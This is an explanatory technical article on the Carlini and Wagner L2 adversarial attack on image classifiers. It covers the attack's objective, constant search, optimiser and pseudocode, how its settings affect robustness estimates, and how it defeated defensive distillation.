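# The Carlini and Wagner L2 attack as a robustness baseline, and how its default settings change the results

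## What an attack can tell you about a model's robustness

The Carlini and Wagner L2 attack, usually shortened to CW attack, tests neural networks that classify images or other inputs. It takes an input that the network classifies correctly and searches for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that makes the network misclassify it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the attack along with L0 and L-infinity versions, which measure the size of a change differently. It became a standard test for claims that a network resists small changes to its inputs.

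The result of a robustness test is often a single number, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. This number depends on the attack's settings and running time as well as on the network. If an evaluator stops the attack too early, the same network gets a better score.

### Classifiers, adversarial examples and distance

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does so by computing one score per class, and these raw scores are the logits, written Z(x) for an input x. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

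softmax(Z)ᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

Softmax converts logits of 5, 3 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "ship" into probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6%, so the network predicts "cat". Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the class with the highest logit always has the highest probability. To change the prediction to "dog", an attacker has to close the gap of 2 between the "cat" and "dog" logits.

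An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The CW attack measures the size of the change by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two images' values. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white gives a distance of 1. A common limit for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, is 0.5, which *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) uses for its public ranking of robust models. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so a distance of 0.5 spread evenly over all of them shifts each by about 0.009, a little more than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

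*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses a different scale, normalising L2 distances by the number of pixels, so the limit of 0.005 it lists for one defence can't be compared directly with the 0.5 above. Any two L2 results need to be on the same scale before they are compared.

The CW attack is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has full access to the model, including its architecture and weights. The attacker can therefore compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defends assuming full access with a principle from cryptography, that a defender cannot count on keeping the method secret. It adds that robustness against an attacker with full access implies robustness against one without it, but not vice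 versa.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, while an untargeted attack may produce any wrong class. The untargeted task is easier in theory, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. However, Carlini and colleagues point out that targeting each wrong class in turn can work better than a single untargeted run. Many untargeted attacks work by lowering the correct class's score and targeted attacks by raising another class's score, so the searches differ slightly. Carlini and Wagner ran only targeted attacks and reported results for a random target class, the easiest one and the hardest one. A distance quoted from their paper is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these it refers to.

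### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Robust accuracy at a given perturbation bound (epsilon) is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every possible change up to that size. Having to account for every change makes the exact figure NP-hard to compute, even for networks with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, so evaluators estimate it.

If an attack finds an adversarial example within the perturbation limit, the model is not robust on that input. If it finds none, either none exists or the attack missed it, and the evaluator can't tell which. The fraction of inputs that the attack fails to break is therefore an upper bound on the model's robustness on the tested inputs.

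A proof works from below. A verifier, a program that reasons about the network mathematically, tries to show that no change within the bound alters the answer. It may fail on an input that is in fact robust, so a count of the proved inputs can be too low but never too high. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write the relation as a bracket:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

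Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bracket a model's true robust accuracy only when both are measured at the same L2 distance. Chiron and colleagues report certified accuracy at a distance of 36/255 (about 0.14) and accuracy under attack at 0.5. One of their networks has a certified accuracy of 55.89% and an accuracy under attack of 47.45%. The certified figure can be higher because it covers only the smaller distance.

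The gap between accuracy under attack and proved accuracy depends a good deal on how the network was trained. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives both figures for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, though for L-infinity distance (the largest change to any single value) and not L2. One network was trained adversarially, meaning that it learned from adversarial examples. It kept 72.41% accuracy under attack at a bound of 2/255, but its proved accuracy was about zero, as the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds. The other network was trained to make proofs possible, and had 68.39% accuracy under attack and 65.08% proved accuracy. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies within a range of about three points. For the adversarially trained network the range is roughly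 zero to 72%, so these figures don't show which network is more robust.

Even for networks designed to have provable robustness, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy widens as the allowed perturbation grows. In *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, exceeded certified accuracy by up to 4.5 points at an L2 distance of 36/255 and by up to 21.7 points at a distance of 1.

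Provable networks also tend to be less accurate on unchanged images. Among the earlier CIFAR-10 networks that *LipNeXt* (2026) lists as trained without extra data, the one with the best certified accuracy at 108/255 (about 0.42) reaches 49.0% at that bound and only 71.6% on unchanged images. Extra training images from an image generator reduce this loss. Two earlier networks trained with them reach 53.3% certified accuracy at the same bound and just over 85% on unchanged images. The adversarially trained network that Chiron and colleagues tested scores 86.99% on unchanged images and 61.88% under AutoAttack at 0.5, while their ordinary network drops from 92.95% to 0.28%. Most networks in use have no useful proof, so an attack's upper estimate of robustness is the only one available.

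The quality of that estimate has varied a lot. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks, which showed that the 0.5% reflected the limits of the earlier attacks. Two years later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attack even though adversarial examples still exist. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also noted the underlying asymmetry, that an attacker needs only one method that works while a defender has to show that none exists.

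A successful attack can also overstate a model's robustness if the adversarial example it finds is further from the original input than necessary. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, using a handwritten-digit network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, small enough for a verifier to find the true minimum distance in many cases. They adapted the CW method to L-infinity and L1 distance (the sum of all the changes) and ran it on ten images with nine wrong target classes each. Where the verifier finished, the distances the attack found were on average within about 12% of the minimum, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. This is a fairly good result for an attack, but it comes from a tiny network and doesn't cover L2. Nobody can run the same comparison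 on a large network because the verifier would not finish.

### From distances to an accuracy

Attacks fall into two families, fixed-budget and minimum-norm. A fixed-budget attack looks for any successful change within a set perturbation bound, so its result for each input is success or failure. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest successful change and returns its distance from the original input. The CW attack is a minimum-norm attack. It weighs distance against misclassification in a single objective and has no built-in bound.

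Turning its distances into an accuracy takes only counting. Let d(x) be the distance that the attack found for input x, with d(x) = 0 if the model already misclassifies the unchanged input and d(x) infinite if the attack found nothing. Then, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it:

accuracy at ε = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) / (number of all inputs)

No d(x) can be smaller than the true minimum for that input, so the result is an upper estimate at every ε.

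For example, given five images that a model classifies correctly, the attack might find adversarial examples for four of them, at distances 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and none for the fifth.

| Perturbation bound | Images broken within it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 5 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.35 | 2 of 5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 40% |
| 1.0 | 4 of 5 | 20% |
| none | 4 of 5 | 20% |

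One run of the attack produces the whole table. A fixed-budget attack would need a separate run for each row or, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes, a binary search over the bound for each image. The rows for other bounds are useful because the ranking of models can depend on the bound. When Scionis and colleagues changed the L2 bound from its usual value on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

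The model classified all five images correctly before the attack, so the 40% accuracy at a bound of 0.5 applies only to correctly classified images. If the five came from a test set on which the model scores 90%, and were representative of the images it classifies correctly, its accuracy over the whole set at that bound would be 90% × 40% = 36%.

Averaging the distances can be even more misleading, because a better attack can raise the mean and make the model appear more robust. The mean of the four distances found is 0.4. If a longer run also breaks the fifth image, at a distance of 2.0, the mean over all successes rises to 0.72. The median avoids this problem as long as the evaluator counts any image the attack fails on as infinitely far away, and it is 0.4 in both runs.

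### Accuracy with and without a bound

In the example, the attack breaks three of the five images within a bound of 0.5, so 40% is an upper estimate of the model's robust accuracy at that bound. The 20% from the same run does not estimate robustness, because it was calculated without a bound.

With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Some change will therefore work against any model that ever answers "dog", and Athalye and colleagues conclude that any classifier should have 0% robustness once the distortion is unbounded. The only exception would be a model that gives the same answer to everything. A working unbounded attack should therefore bring accuracy close to zero, and any remaining accuracy is a sign that the attack is failing. In the example, the attack failed on the fifth image. That image may well be hard to break within 0.5,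 but the failure is the only evidence of that from this run.

Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluations using an unbounded attack report the distances instead of the success rate, or else state a threshold and count every adversarial example beyond it as a failed attack. If a table gives "accuracy under CW" without a bound, the reader cannot tell what the figure measures.

Reducing accuracy to zero without a distance bound is necessary but not sufficient for an attack to be reliable. In the five-image example, if a better run breaks the fifth image at a distance of 2.0, accuracy without a bound falls from 20% to zero, while accuracy at 0.5 stays at 40%. If the better run instead reduces the fourth image's distance from 0.8 to 0.45, accuracy at 0.5 falls from 40% to 20%, while accuracy without a bound stays the same. Accuracy without a bound can therefore show that an attack failed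 to find an adversarial example, but not that the distances it returned are too long.

A defence can pass the usual checks for gradient masking and still be less robust than it appears. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) examined four defences whose robustness earlier tests had overstated. None showed the usual signs of gradient masking, and against one of them, Sense, an unbounded attack succeeded on 100% of inputs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence based on random noise that passed five checks for gradient masking, including the unbounded attack, but an attack that accounted for the randomness still defeated it. An evaluator therefore needs other checks too, such as whether more iterations still change the result.

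A model's accuracy under attack depends on both the model and the attack, so a report of 40% accuracy under the CW attack may partly reflect the attack's settings. Scionis and colleagues point out that when a model scores well against AutoAttack at a fixed bound, the evaluator cannot tell whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. The problem is greater with the CW attack, because AutoAttack fixes its settings in advance, while the CW attack leaves many of them to the user or to a library's defaults. Croce and colleagues name step size and the number of iterations as settings that can make a model look more robust than it is. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results, so the choice of library matters too.

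## How the attack finds a small change, step by step

For an input x and a wrong class t, the CW attack starts from a minimisation problem with two conditions on the change δ:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ such that the model assigns x + δ to class t, and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

The second condition keeps the changed input a valid image. Gradient descent can't solve the problem in this form. It lowers a quantity by following its slope in small steps, but the predicted class has no slope to follow. Almost every small change to the image leaves a prediction of "cat" unchanged, and the few that do change it switch it abruptly to another class, such as "dog".

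Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition on the class with a function f that falls gradually as the image approaches class t and reaches zero where the model switches to t. They add this function to the squared distance:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

Squaring the distance simplifies its gradient and doesn't change which successful δ is the smallest. The trade-off constant c sets how much weight misclassification gets against distance. Optimisation textbooks call this weighted approach a penalty method. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, describe such methods as widely applicable but slow, partly because the right weight is hard to choose. In theory, some value of c gives the penalised problem the same best solution as the original constrained one. That value differs from one input to the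 next, so the attack has to search for it.

An older attack by Szegedy and colleagues also minimised a weighted sum of distance and misclassification loss. The CW attack differs mainly in its choice of f and in how it keeps pixel values valid.

### The misclassification term

Write x′ for the changed image. For a targeted attack, f compares the logit of the target class with the largest of the other logits:

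f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The picture from the previous section has logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "ship". With "dog" as the target, f is 5 − 3 = 2, and with "ship" it is 5. If a change to the picture brings the logits to 4, 4.5 and 0, the gap for "dog" becomes 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, and with κ = 0 the cut-off raises f to 0.

Without the cut-off, the search could keep lowering the objective by making the picture more and more like a dog, even as the distance grew. The cut-off makes f flat beyond the boundary between the two classes. Only the distance term still has a slope there, so the search moves the picture back towards the original.

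The confidence κ sets how far "dog" must lead before f stops falling. At κ = 2, it must lead by 2 logits, so the model misclassifies the resulting picture more confidently, but the picture is further from the original. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0, which is also the right choice for an evaluator who wants the smallest distance.

The untargeted version needs only the correct class y to lose its lead. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, write it as:

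f(x′) = max( Z(x′)ᵧ − max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ y} , −κ )

This version pushes towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and that class can change during the search.

The code in *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) uses a slightly different formula, in which the targeted term is the larger of 0 and the gap plus κ. This exceeds the f above by exactly κ everywhere, so the gradients are the same. To test for success, the code subtracts κ from t's logit and checks whether it is still the highest. An image that crosses the boundary by less than κ therefore counts as a failure, even though the model misclassifies it.

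### What the trade-off constant does

A linear model with two classes shows the effect of c. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 logit at the original input, and the gradient of this gap has a length of 2, so that the gap shrinks by 2 for each unit of distance in the best direction. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the boundary lies at a distance of 1/2 = 0.5. After a move of length d in the best direction, the objective with κ = 0 is:

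d² + c · max(1 − 2d, 0)

Before the boundary, the slope of this expression is 2d − 2c. It is negative while d is smaller than c, so the search moves outwards until d equals c. With c = 0.1 it stops at a distance of 0.1, where the correct class still leads by 0.8. The attack fails, although an adversarial example exists at 0.5. The search reaches the boundary only when c is at least 0.5, and any larger c leaves the minimum at 0.5 because f is zero from there on.

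More generally, for a gap G and a gradient of length L, the boundary lies at a distance of G/L, and c must be at least 2G/L². In the example, raising κ to 1 increases both the required distance and the required c to 1.

The formula also shows why one fixed c can't suit every model. Multiplying a model's logits by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it multiplies both G and L by 10, so the required c falls to a tenth. Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), warn that the logit loss depends on the scale of the logits, and that an extreme scale could in principle cause gradient masking. A search over c offsets much of this because, with κ = 0, multiplying the logits by 10 has the same effect on the objective as multiplying c by 10.

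The required c also depends on the pixel scale. Squared distances are 65,025 times as large for pixel values from 0 to 255 as for values from 0 to 1, so c must be larger by the same factor. Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *carlini wagner*, a port of the original code, avoids this by normalising the squared distance using the range of the pixel values.

The best c varies widely, even within one dataset at one scale. In 2018, Rony and colleagues recorded the CW attack's final values of c for MNIST digits, using nine search steps, and found that they ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32). Adversarially trained models often needed higher values. The formula predicts this for any model whose boundary is further away and whose gap changes more slowly, because 2G/L² equals twice the distance to the boundary divided by L.

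### How the attack searches for c

The code keeps a lower and an upper limit on c for each image. If a search step fails, c becomes the new lower limit, and if it succeeds, c becomes the new upper limit. Until a step succeeds, the code multiplies c by ten after each failure. After the first success, it sets each new c to the midpoint between the two limits.

Applied to the linear example, with a first guess of 0.01, the rule gives this sequence:

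| Search step | c | Distance where the search settles | Remaining gap | Result | Next c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | failure | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | failure | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | success | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 | success | 0.325 |
| 5 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.35 | failure | 0.4375 |
| 6 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.125 | failure | 0.49375 |

At exactly 0.5 the two classes tie. The gradient steps repeatedly cross the boundary, and the attack stores the closest image it has seen on the wrong side, so the distance it reports is slightly above 0.5. It keeps the best image from all search steps, so a later step can't replace it with a worse one.

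In the linear example, the steps after the third don't improve the result. On a real network they usually do, because a large c changes the path that gradient descent takes. The first iterations then move in whatever direction lowers f fastest, and the distance term has almost no effect. Where the boundary is curved, they can reach it at a point further from the original image than necessary. The distance term then has to move the image along the boundary against a much stronger misclassification term.

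Carlini and Wagner measured the effect by running the attack on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but it found adversarial examples at larger distances. They concluded that the smallest c at which the attack succeeds is often the best choice. That c gave a distance within 5% of the smallest distance that gradient descent found at any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. The true minimum could be smaller, since gradient descent may not have found it.

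Some users skip the search for c to save time. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, mentions fixing c as a way to speed up the attack. In the linear example, with c fixed at 0.4, the attack fails on an input whose boundary lies at 0.5, and the evaluator wrongly records that input as robust at every bound.

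A search with too few steps can fail in the same way, since it may end before c has grown large enough for a first success. The original code has a partial safeguard: if the user asks for ten or more search steps, the last step sets c to the search's upper limit. That limit is the smallest c that has worked for the image, or its starting value of 10¹⁰ if none has.

### Keeping the pixel values valid

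An ordinary gradient step can push a pixel below 0 or above 1. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of preventing this.

Projected gradient descent takes a normal step and then clips every value back into the allowed range. This can disturb optimisers that use information from earlier steps, because that information doesn't account for the clipping. Clipped gradient descent leaves the stored values alone and clips them only inside f. A value can then drift far outside the range, where small changes to it don't affect the clipped image. The gradient of f for that value is zero there, so minimising f doesn't move it back.

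The CW attack uses a change of variables. It replaces each pixel value with a function of a new variable w that can be any real number:

x′ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1. The search can therefore adjust w freely. It starts from w = arctanh(2x − 1), which reproduces the original image.

For a completely black or white pixel this starting value would be infinite, so the code first shrinks the pixel values very slightly. It expects values from −0.5 to 0.5 and multiplies them by 1.999999, rather than 2, before taking the arctanh. If the images are scaled from 0 to 1 instead, every value above roughly 0.5 gives an undefined result.

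The change of variables makes pixels near the ends of the range respond more slowly to changes in w. The slope of x′ with respect to w is 2x′(1 − x′), which is 0.5 for a middle grey but only about 0.02 for a value of 0.01. A fully black pixel starts at w ≈ −7.6 in the original code, and the search has to raise w to about −1.1 to brighten it to 0.1. In datasets such as MNIST, this affects most pixels because most of each picture is black.

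### The optimiser

The attack minimises its objective with Adam, a form of gradient descent that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed for training models. Adam keeps two running averages for each variable, one of the gradient g and one of its square. With the usual settings, each iteration computes:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

w ← w − α · m̂ / (√v̂ + 10⁻⁸)

Here m̂ and v̂ are the two averages, corrected for having started at zero, and α is the learning rate. Dividing by √v̂ largely cancels the size of the gradient. If every gradient were 100 times larger, m̂ and √v̂ would also be 100 times larger, and the step would hardly change. Kingma and Ba show that the size of each step is at most about α.

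This especially helps dark pixels, whose gradients are tiny because of the tanh function. Adam rescales each variable separately, so their variables can still move by about α per iteration unless the gradient is so small that the constant 10⁻⁸ dominates. With steps of 0.01, the original code's learning rate, a black pixel would need about 650 iterations to reach a value of 0.1.

Carlini and Wagner also tried plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum, which produced adversarial examples of the same quality as Adam's but took much longer. Their code resets Adam's averages and returns w to the original image at the start of each search step, so no step starts from the image that an earlier one found.

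### The comparison of seven loss functions

The logit gap was one of seven candidates for f. Carlini and Wagner tested each one with all three ways of keeping pixels valid, on 1,000 MNIST instances. Every attack ran for 20 search steps of 10,000 iterations each, so a shortage of iterations is unlikely to explain the differences. "Best" refers to the easiest target class, "average" to a random one and "worst" to the hardest one.

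The table gives the results Carlini and Wagner report for the tanh change of variables. Each cell shows the mean L2 distance of the successful attacks and the success rate.

| Loss | What it measures | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f2 | gap between probabilities | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
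| f3 | smooth version of f2 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4 | target probability below one half | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5 | logarithm of a probability | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| f6 | gap between logits | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f7 | smooth version of f6 | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The f6 distances are larger than those the same paper reports for the finished attack on MNIST, where the average-case distance is 1.76. It is therefore better to compare the rows with each other than with other results.

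The losses f2 and f6 both subtract the target's score from the largest other score and set negative results to zero. They differ only in that f2 uses probabilities and f6 uses logits. With the tanh change of variables, f6 always succeeded, while f2 succeeded in 80% of the best cases, 44% of the average cases and 18% of the worst.

The softmax function causes this difference. When a model gives the correct class a probability of almost 1, the probabilities of all the other classes are almost 0. A small change to the image then moves the logits noticeably but hardly moves the probabilities, so the gradient of f2 is close to zero and gives the search no direction. The hardest target classes tend to start with the lowest probabilities, which fits the low success rate in the worst case.

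The tanh change of variables probably made f2 less effective, since it further shrinks the gradients of dark and bright pixels. With projected gradient descent, f2 still succeeded in 53% of the worst cases.

The mean distances for f2 cover only the attacks that succeeded, so its worst-case mean of 2.93 isn't comparable with the 6.03 for f6.

An evaluator can turn f6 into f2 by accident. The attack needs logits, but many models return probabilities because their last layer is softmax. If the attack receives probabilities, it computes the gap between those instead, which is f2. According to the instructions in *nn robust attacks* (Carlini, 2016), the repository for the paper's code, the prediction function should not include softmax. The code for the L0 version, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), stops with an error if the model's outputs all lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

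How the attack kept pixels valid mattered much less than the choice of loss. With f6, the average-case distance was 3.47 for the tanh change of variables, 3.41 for projected gradient descent and 4.11 for clipped gradient descent, which clips inside f. The worst-case distances were 6.03, 5.89 and 7.50. The tanh change clearly beat clipping, but projection did as well or slightly better. The CW attack's strength in this test therefore came mostly from the logit loss, and an implementation that uses projection isn't necessarily weaker.

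### Why cross-entropy has no single good constant

Cross-entropy is the standard loss for training classifiers. For a class y with probability pᵧ, it is −log pᵧ. An untargeted attack can try to raise this loss for the correct class, which means minimising log pᵧ. Croce and Hein give the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image as:

(pᵧ − 1) ∇Zᵧ + Σ pᵢ ∇Zᵢ, summed over all i ≠ y

If the model is almost certain of y, then pᵧ is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so all the terms are very small. A computer's limited precision can round them to exactly 0.

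Another linear example shows how this affects c. Suppose the correct class leads by 10 logits and the gradient has length 2, as before, so the boundary is at a distance of 5. With the logit loss, the attack reaches the boundary only if c is at least 2 × 10 / 2² = 5, and it then stops there.

With log pᵧ in place of f, moving outwards from a distance d lowers the objective only if c is larger than d / (1 − pᵧ). Near the original image, 1 − pᵧ is tiny. At d = 0.5, for example, the correct class still leads by 9 logits, and c has to exceed about 4,050. At the boundary, where pᵧ is one half, a c of just over 10 would be enough. Moving away from the original image requires the larger value, but with that value the search doesn't stop at the boundary, because log pᵧ falls without limit as pᵧ shrinks. With c = 4,100 and no limits on pixel values, the minimum is at a distance of about 4,100, although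 the nearest adversarial example is at 5.

Storing the closest successful image found on the way out reduces the problem, but the search still spends almost all of its time away from the smallest successful change. With a smaller c, the search gets stuck near the start, so no single value of c works both there and at the boundary.

Carlini and Wagner found a similar pattern on real networks. They report that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss was about 2⁻²⁰ on average around the original image and about 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of roughly 500,000. For f4, which depends directly on the target's probability, the average c found by the search was 10⁶. Their explanation is that the target's logit changes almost linearly from the original image to the adversarial example, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at the start.

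This explanation fits f4 and the untargeted cross-entropy better than it fits a targeted cross-entropy. When the model gives class y nearly all the probability, minimising −log pₜ for a target class t gives a gradient of roughly ∇Zᵧ − ∇Zₜ, which is the gradient of the logit gap between the two classes. Minimising a targeted cross-entropy should therefore easily move the image away from its starting point. The main weakness of this loss is that it keeps falling after the image crosses the decision boundary, which rewards extra distance.

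It is unclear from the published formulas exactly which losses were tested. As printed, f1 has a sign error that would push the image away from the target class, and f5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. If both errors were fixed in the obvious way, the two losses would differ only by a constant, yet the distances for f5 were within 7% of those for f6, while those for f1 were 25% to 29% worse. The comparison is strong evidence against losses that depend directly on probabilities, but weaker evidence against a correctly written targeted cross-entropy.

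Rony and colleagues (2018) describe the same two difficulties with cross-entropy in general. It has no upper limit, so it can dominate the objective, and it can grow by several orders of magnitude during a search, which makes it hard to choose a learning rate. Their attack still uses cross-entropy, but it rescales each gradient to length 1 and controls the distance separately, so it needs no trade-off constant.

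Croce and Hein show how much the flat start can distort a robustness estimate. They tested a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. A fixed-budget L-infinity attack using cross-entropy was ineffective against it. After they divided the model's logits by a constant, which doesn't change its predictions, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

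### Restarts and rounding

Gradient descent can settle in a local minimum, a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner describe running the search from several random starting points. They draw these points from a ball around the original image whose radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. In an early version of their paper, they report that the restarts cut the distance between the original image and the adversarial example by 12% on average.

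The code in *l2_attack.py* has no random restarts, so an evaluator who wants them has to add them. The repeated search steps are only a partial substitute, because they change c but always start from the original image.

In the last step of the paper's procedure, Carlini and Wagner round each pixel value to the nearest whole number, because the search treats values as continuous while an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. If rounding makes the attack less effective, they repair the image with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time.

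Rounding matters more for the CW attack than for cruder attacks because the CW attack makes smaller changes. Rounding moves each value by at most half a step, about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture, these errors can add up to an L2 distance of 0.11. On the paper's CIFAR-10 network, the attack needed an average distance of 0.17 for the easiest target class. Rounding can therefore move an image that is just across the boundary back to the correct side. Carlini and Wagner report success rates for rounded images, but their code returns the continuous values, so results from the code alone can be slightly more favourable to the attacker than results for real image files.

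### The complete algorithm

The pseudocode below follows the targeted attack in the original code for a single image, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An untargeted attack replaces the gap with the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and subtracts κ from the best wrong class's logit when it checks for success. The pseudocode omits the optional early abort, which ends a search step when the loss has stopped falling, and the special last step of long searches.

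If no search step succeeds, the original code returns an array of zeros, which is a uniform grey picture on its scale from −0.5 to 0.5. The evaluator has to record such an input as a failed attack, even if the model gives a wrong answer for the grey picture.

```
inputs:  image x, target class t, first guess for c,
         confidence κ, learning rate α,
         number of search steps S, number of iterations N

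lower ← 0
upper ← infinity
best_distance ← infinity
best_image ← none

repeat S times:                              # search steps
    w ← arctanh(2x − 1)                      # x shrunk slightly first
    reset Adam's running averages
    success ← false

    repeat N times:                          # iterations
        x′ ← (tanh(w) + 1) / 2
        gap ← largest logit other than t, minus logit of t
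        objective ← ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(gap, −κ)

        if t has the highest logit even after subtracting κ:
            success ← true
            if ‖x′ − x‖₂ < best_distance:
                best_distance ← ‖x′ − x‖₂
                best_image ← x′

        update w with one Adam step of learning rate α
            on the gradient of the objective

    if success:
        upper ← min(upper, c)
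    else:
        lower ← max(lower, c)

    if upper is finite:
        c ← (lower + upper) / 2
    else:
        c ← 10 · c

return best_image, best_distance
# the paper also rounds best_image to whole pixel values
# and repairs it if necessary
```

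## How the attack became a reference point

Carlini and Wagner first used the attack against defensive distillation, one of the few defences at the time with strong published results. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had proposed the defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It needs only one extra round of training and no adversarial examples.

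The method divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. With logits of 5, 3 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 88% at T = 1, but at T = 100 each class gets about a third.

The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records the class probabilities it outputs for each training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce these probabilities instead of the plain labels. For normal use, the defender sets the second network's temperature back to 1.

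The probabilities carry more information than a label. They can show, for example, that a badly written 7 looks a little like a 1. Papernot and colleagues expected a network trained on them to react less to small changes in its input, and the gradients seemed to confirm this. At T = 100, the mean gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network.

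They tested the defence with JSMA, an L0 attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. They made 900 attempts per network, aiming each of 100 images at each of the nine wrong classes. At T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on unchanged images moved by less than 1.4 points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step.

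### Why the earlier attacks failed

During training, the softmax divides the distilled network's logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. They stay that large when the temperature is set back to 1. Carlini and Wagner measured the sum of the logits' absolute values, which averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one.

Suppose a distilled network has logits of 500, 300 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "ship". At T = 100, these give the familiar 88%, 12% and 0.6%. At T = 1, the probability of "dog" is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use can't represent anything that small, so the computer stores 0 for "dog" and exactly 1 for "cat". Every term in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then zero. The tiny gradients that had looked like low sensitivity were largely a product of this scaling, which by itself doesn't move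 the boundary between two classes.

DeepFool and the attack by Szegedy and colleagues, both L2 attacks, failed because of these zero gradients. The Szegedy attack worked again once Carlini and Wagner either replaced its loss with their logit loss or divided the logits by T before the softmax.

The two versions of JSMA failed against defensive distillation for different reasons. The version that Papernot and colleagues tested uses probabilities, so its gradients vanished. The other uses logits but treats all changes in them as equally important. It may reject a pixel change that raises the target class's logit by 10 because the same change raises another class's logit by 15, even when that other class has no chance of being predicted. Distillation makes these irrelevant changes larger. FGSM kept failing even after Carlini and Wagner rescaled the logits, and they could not explain why.

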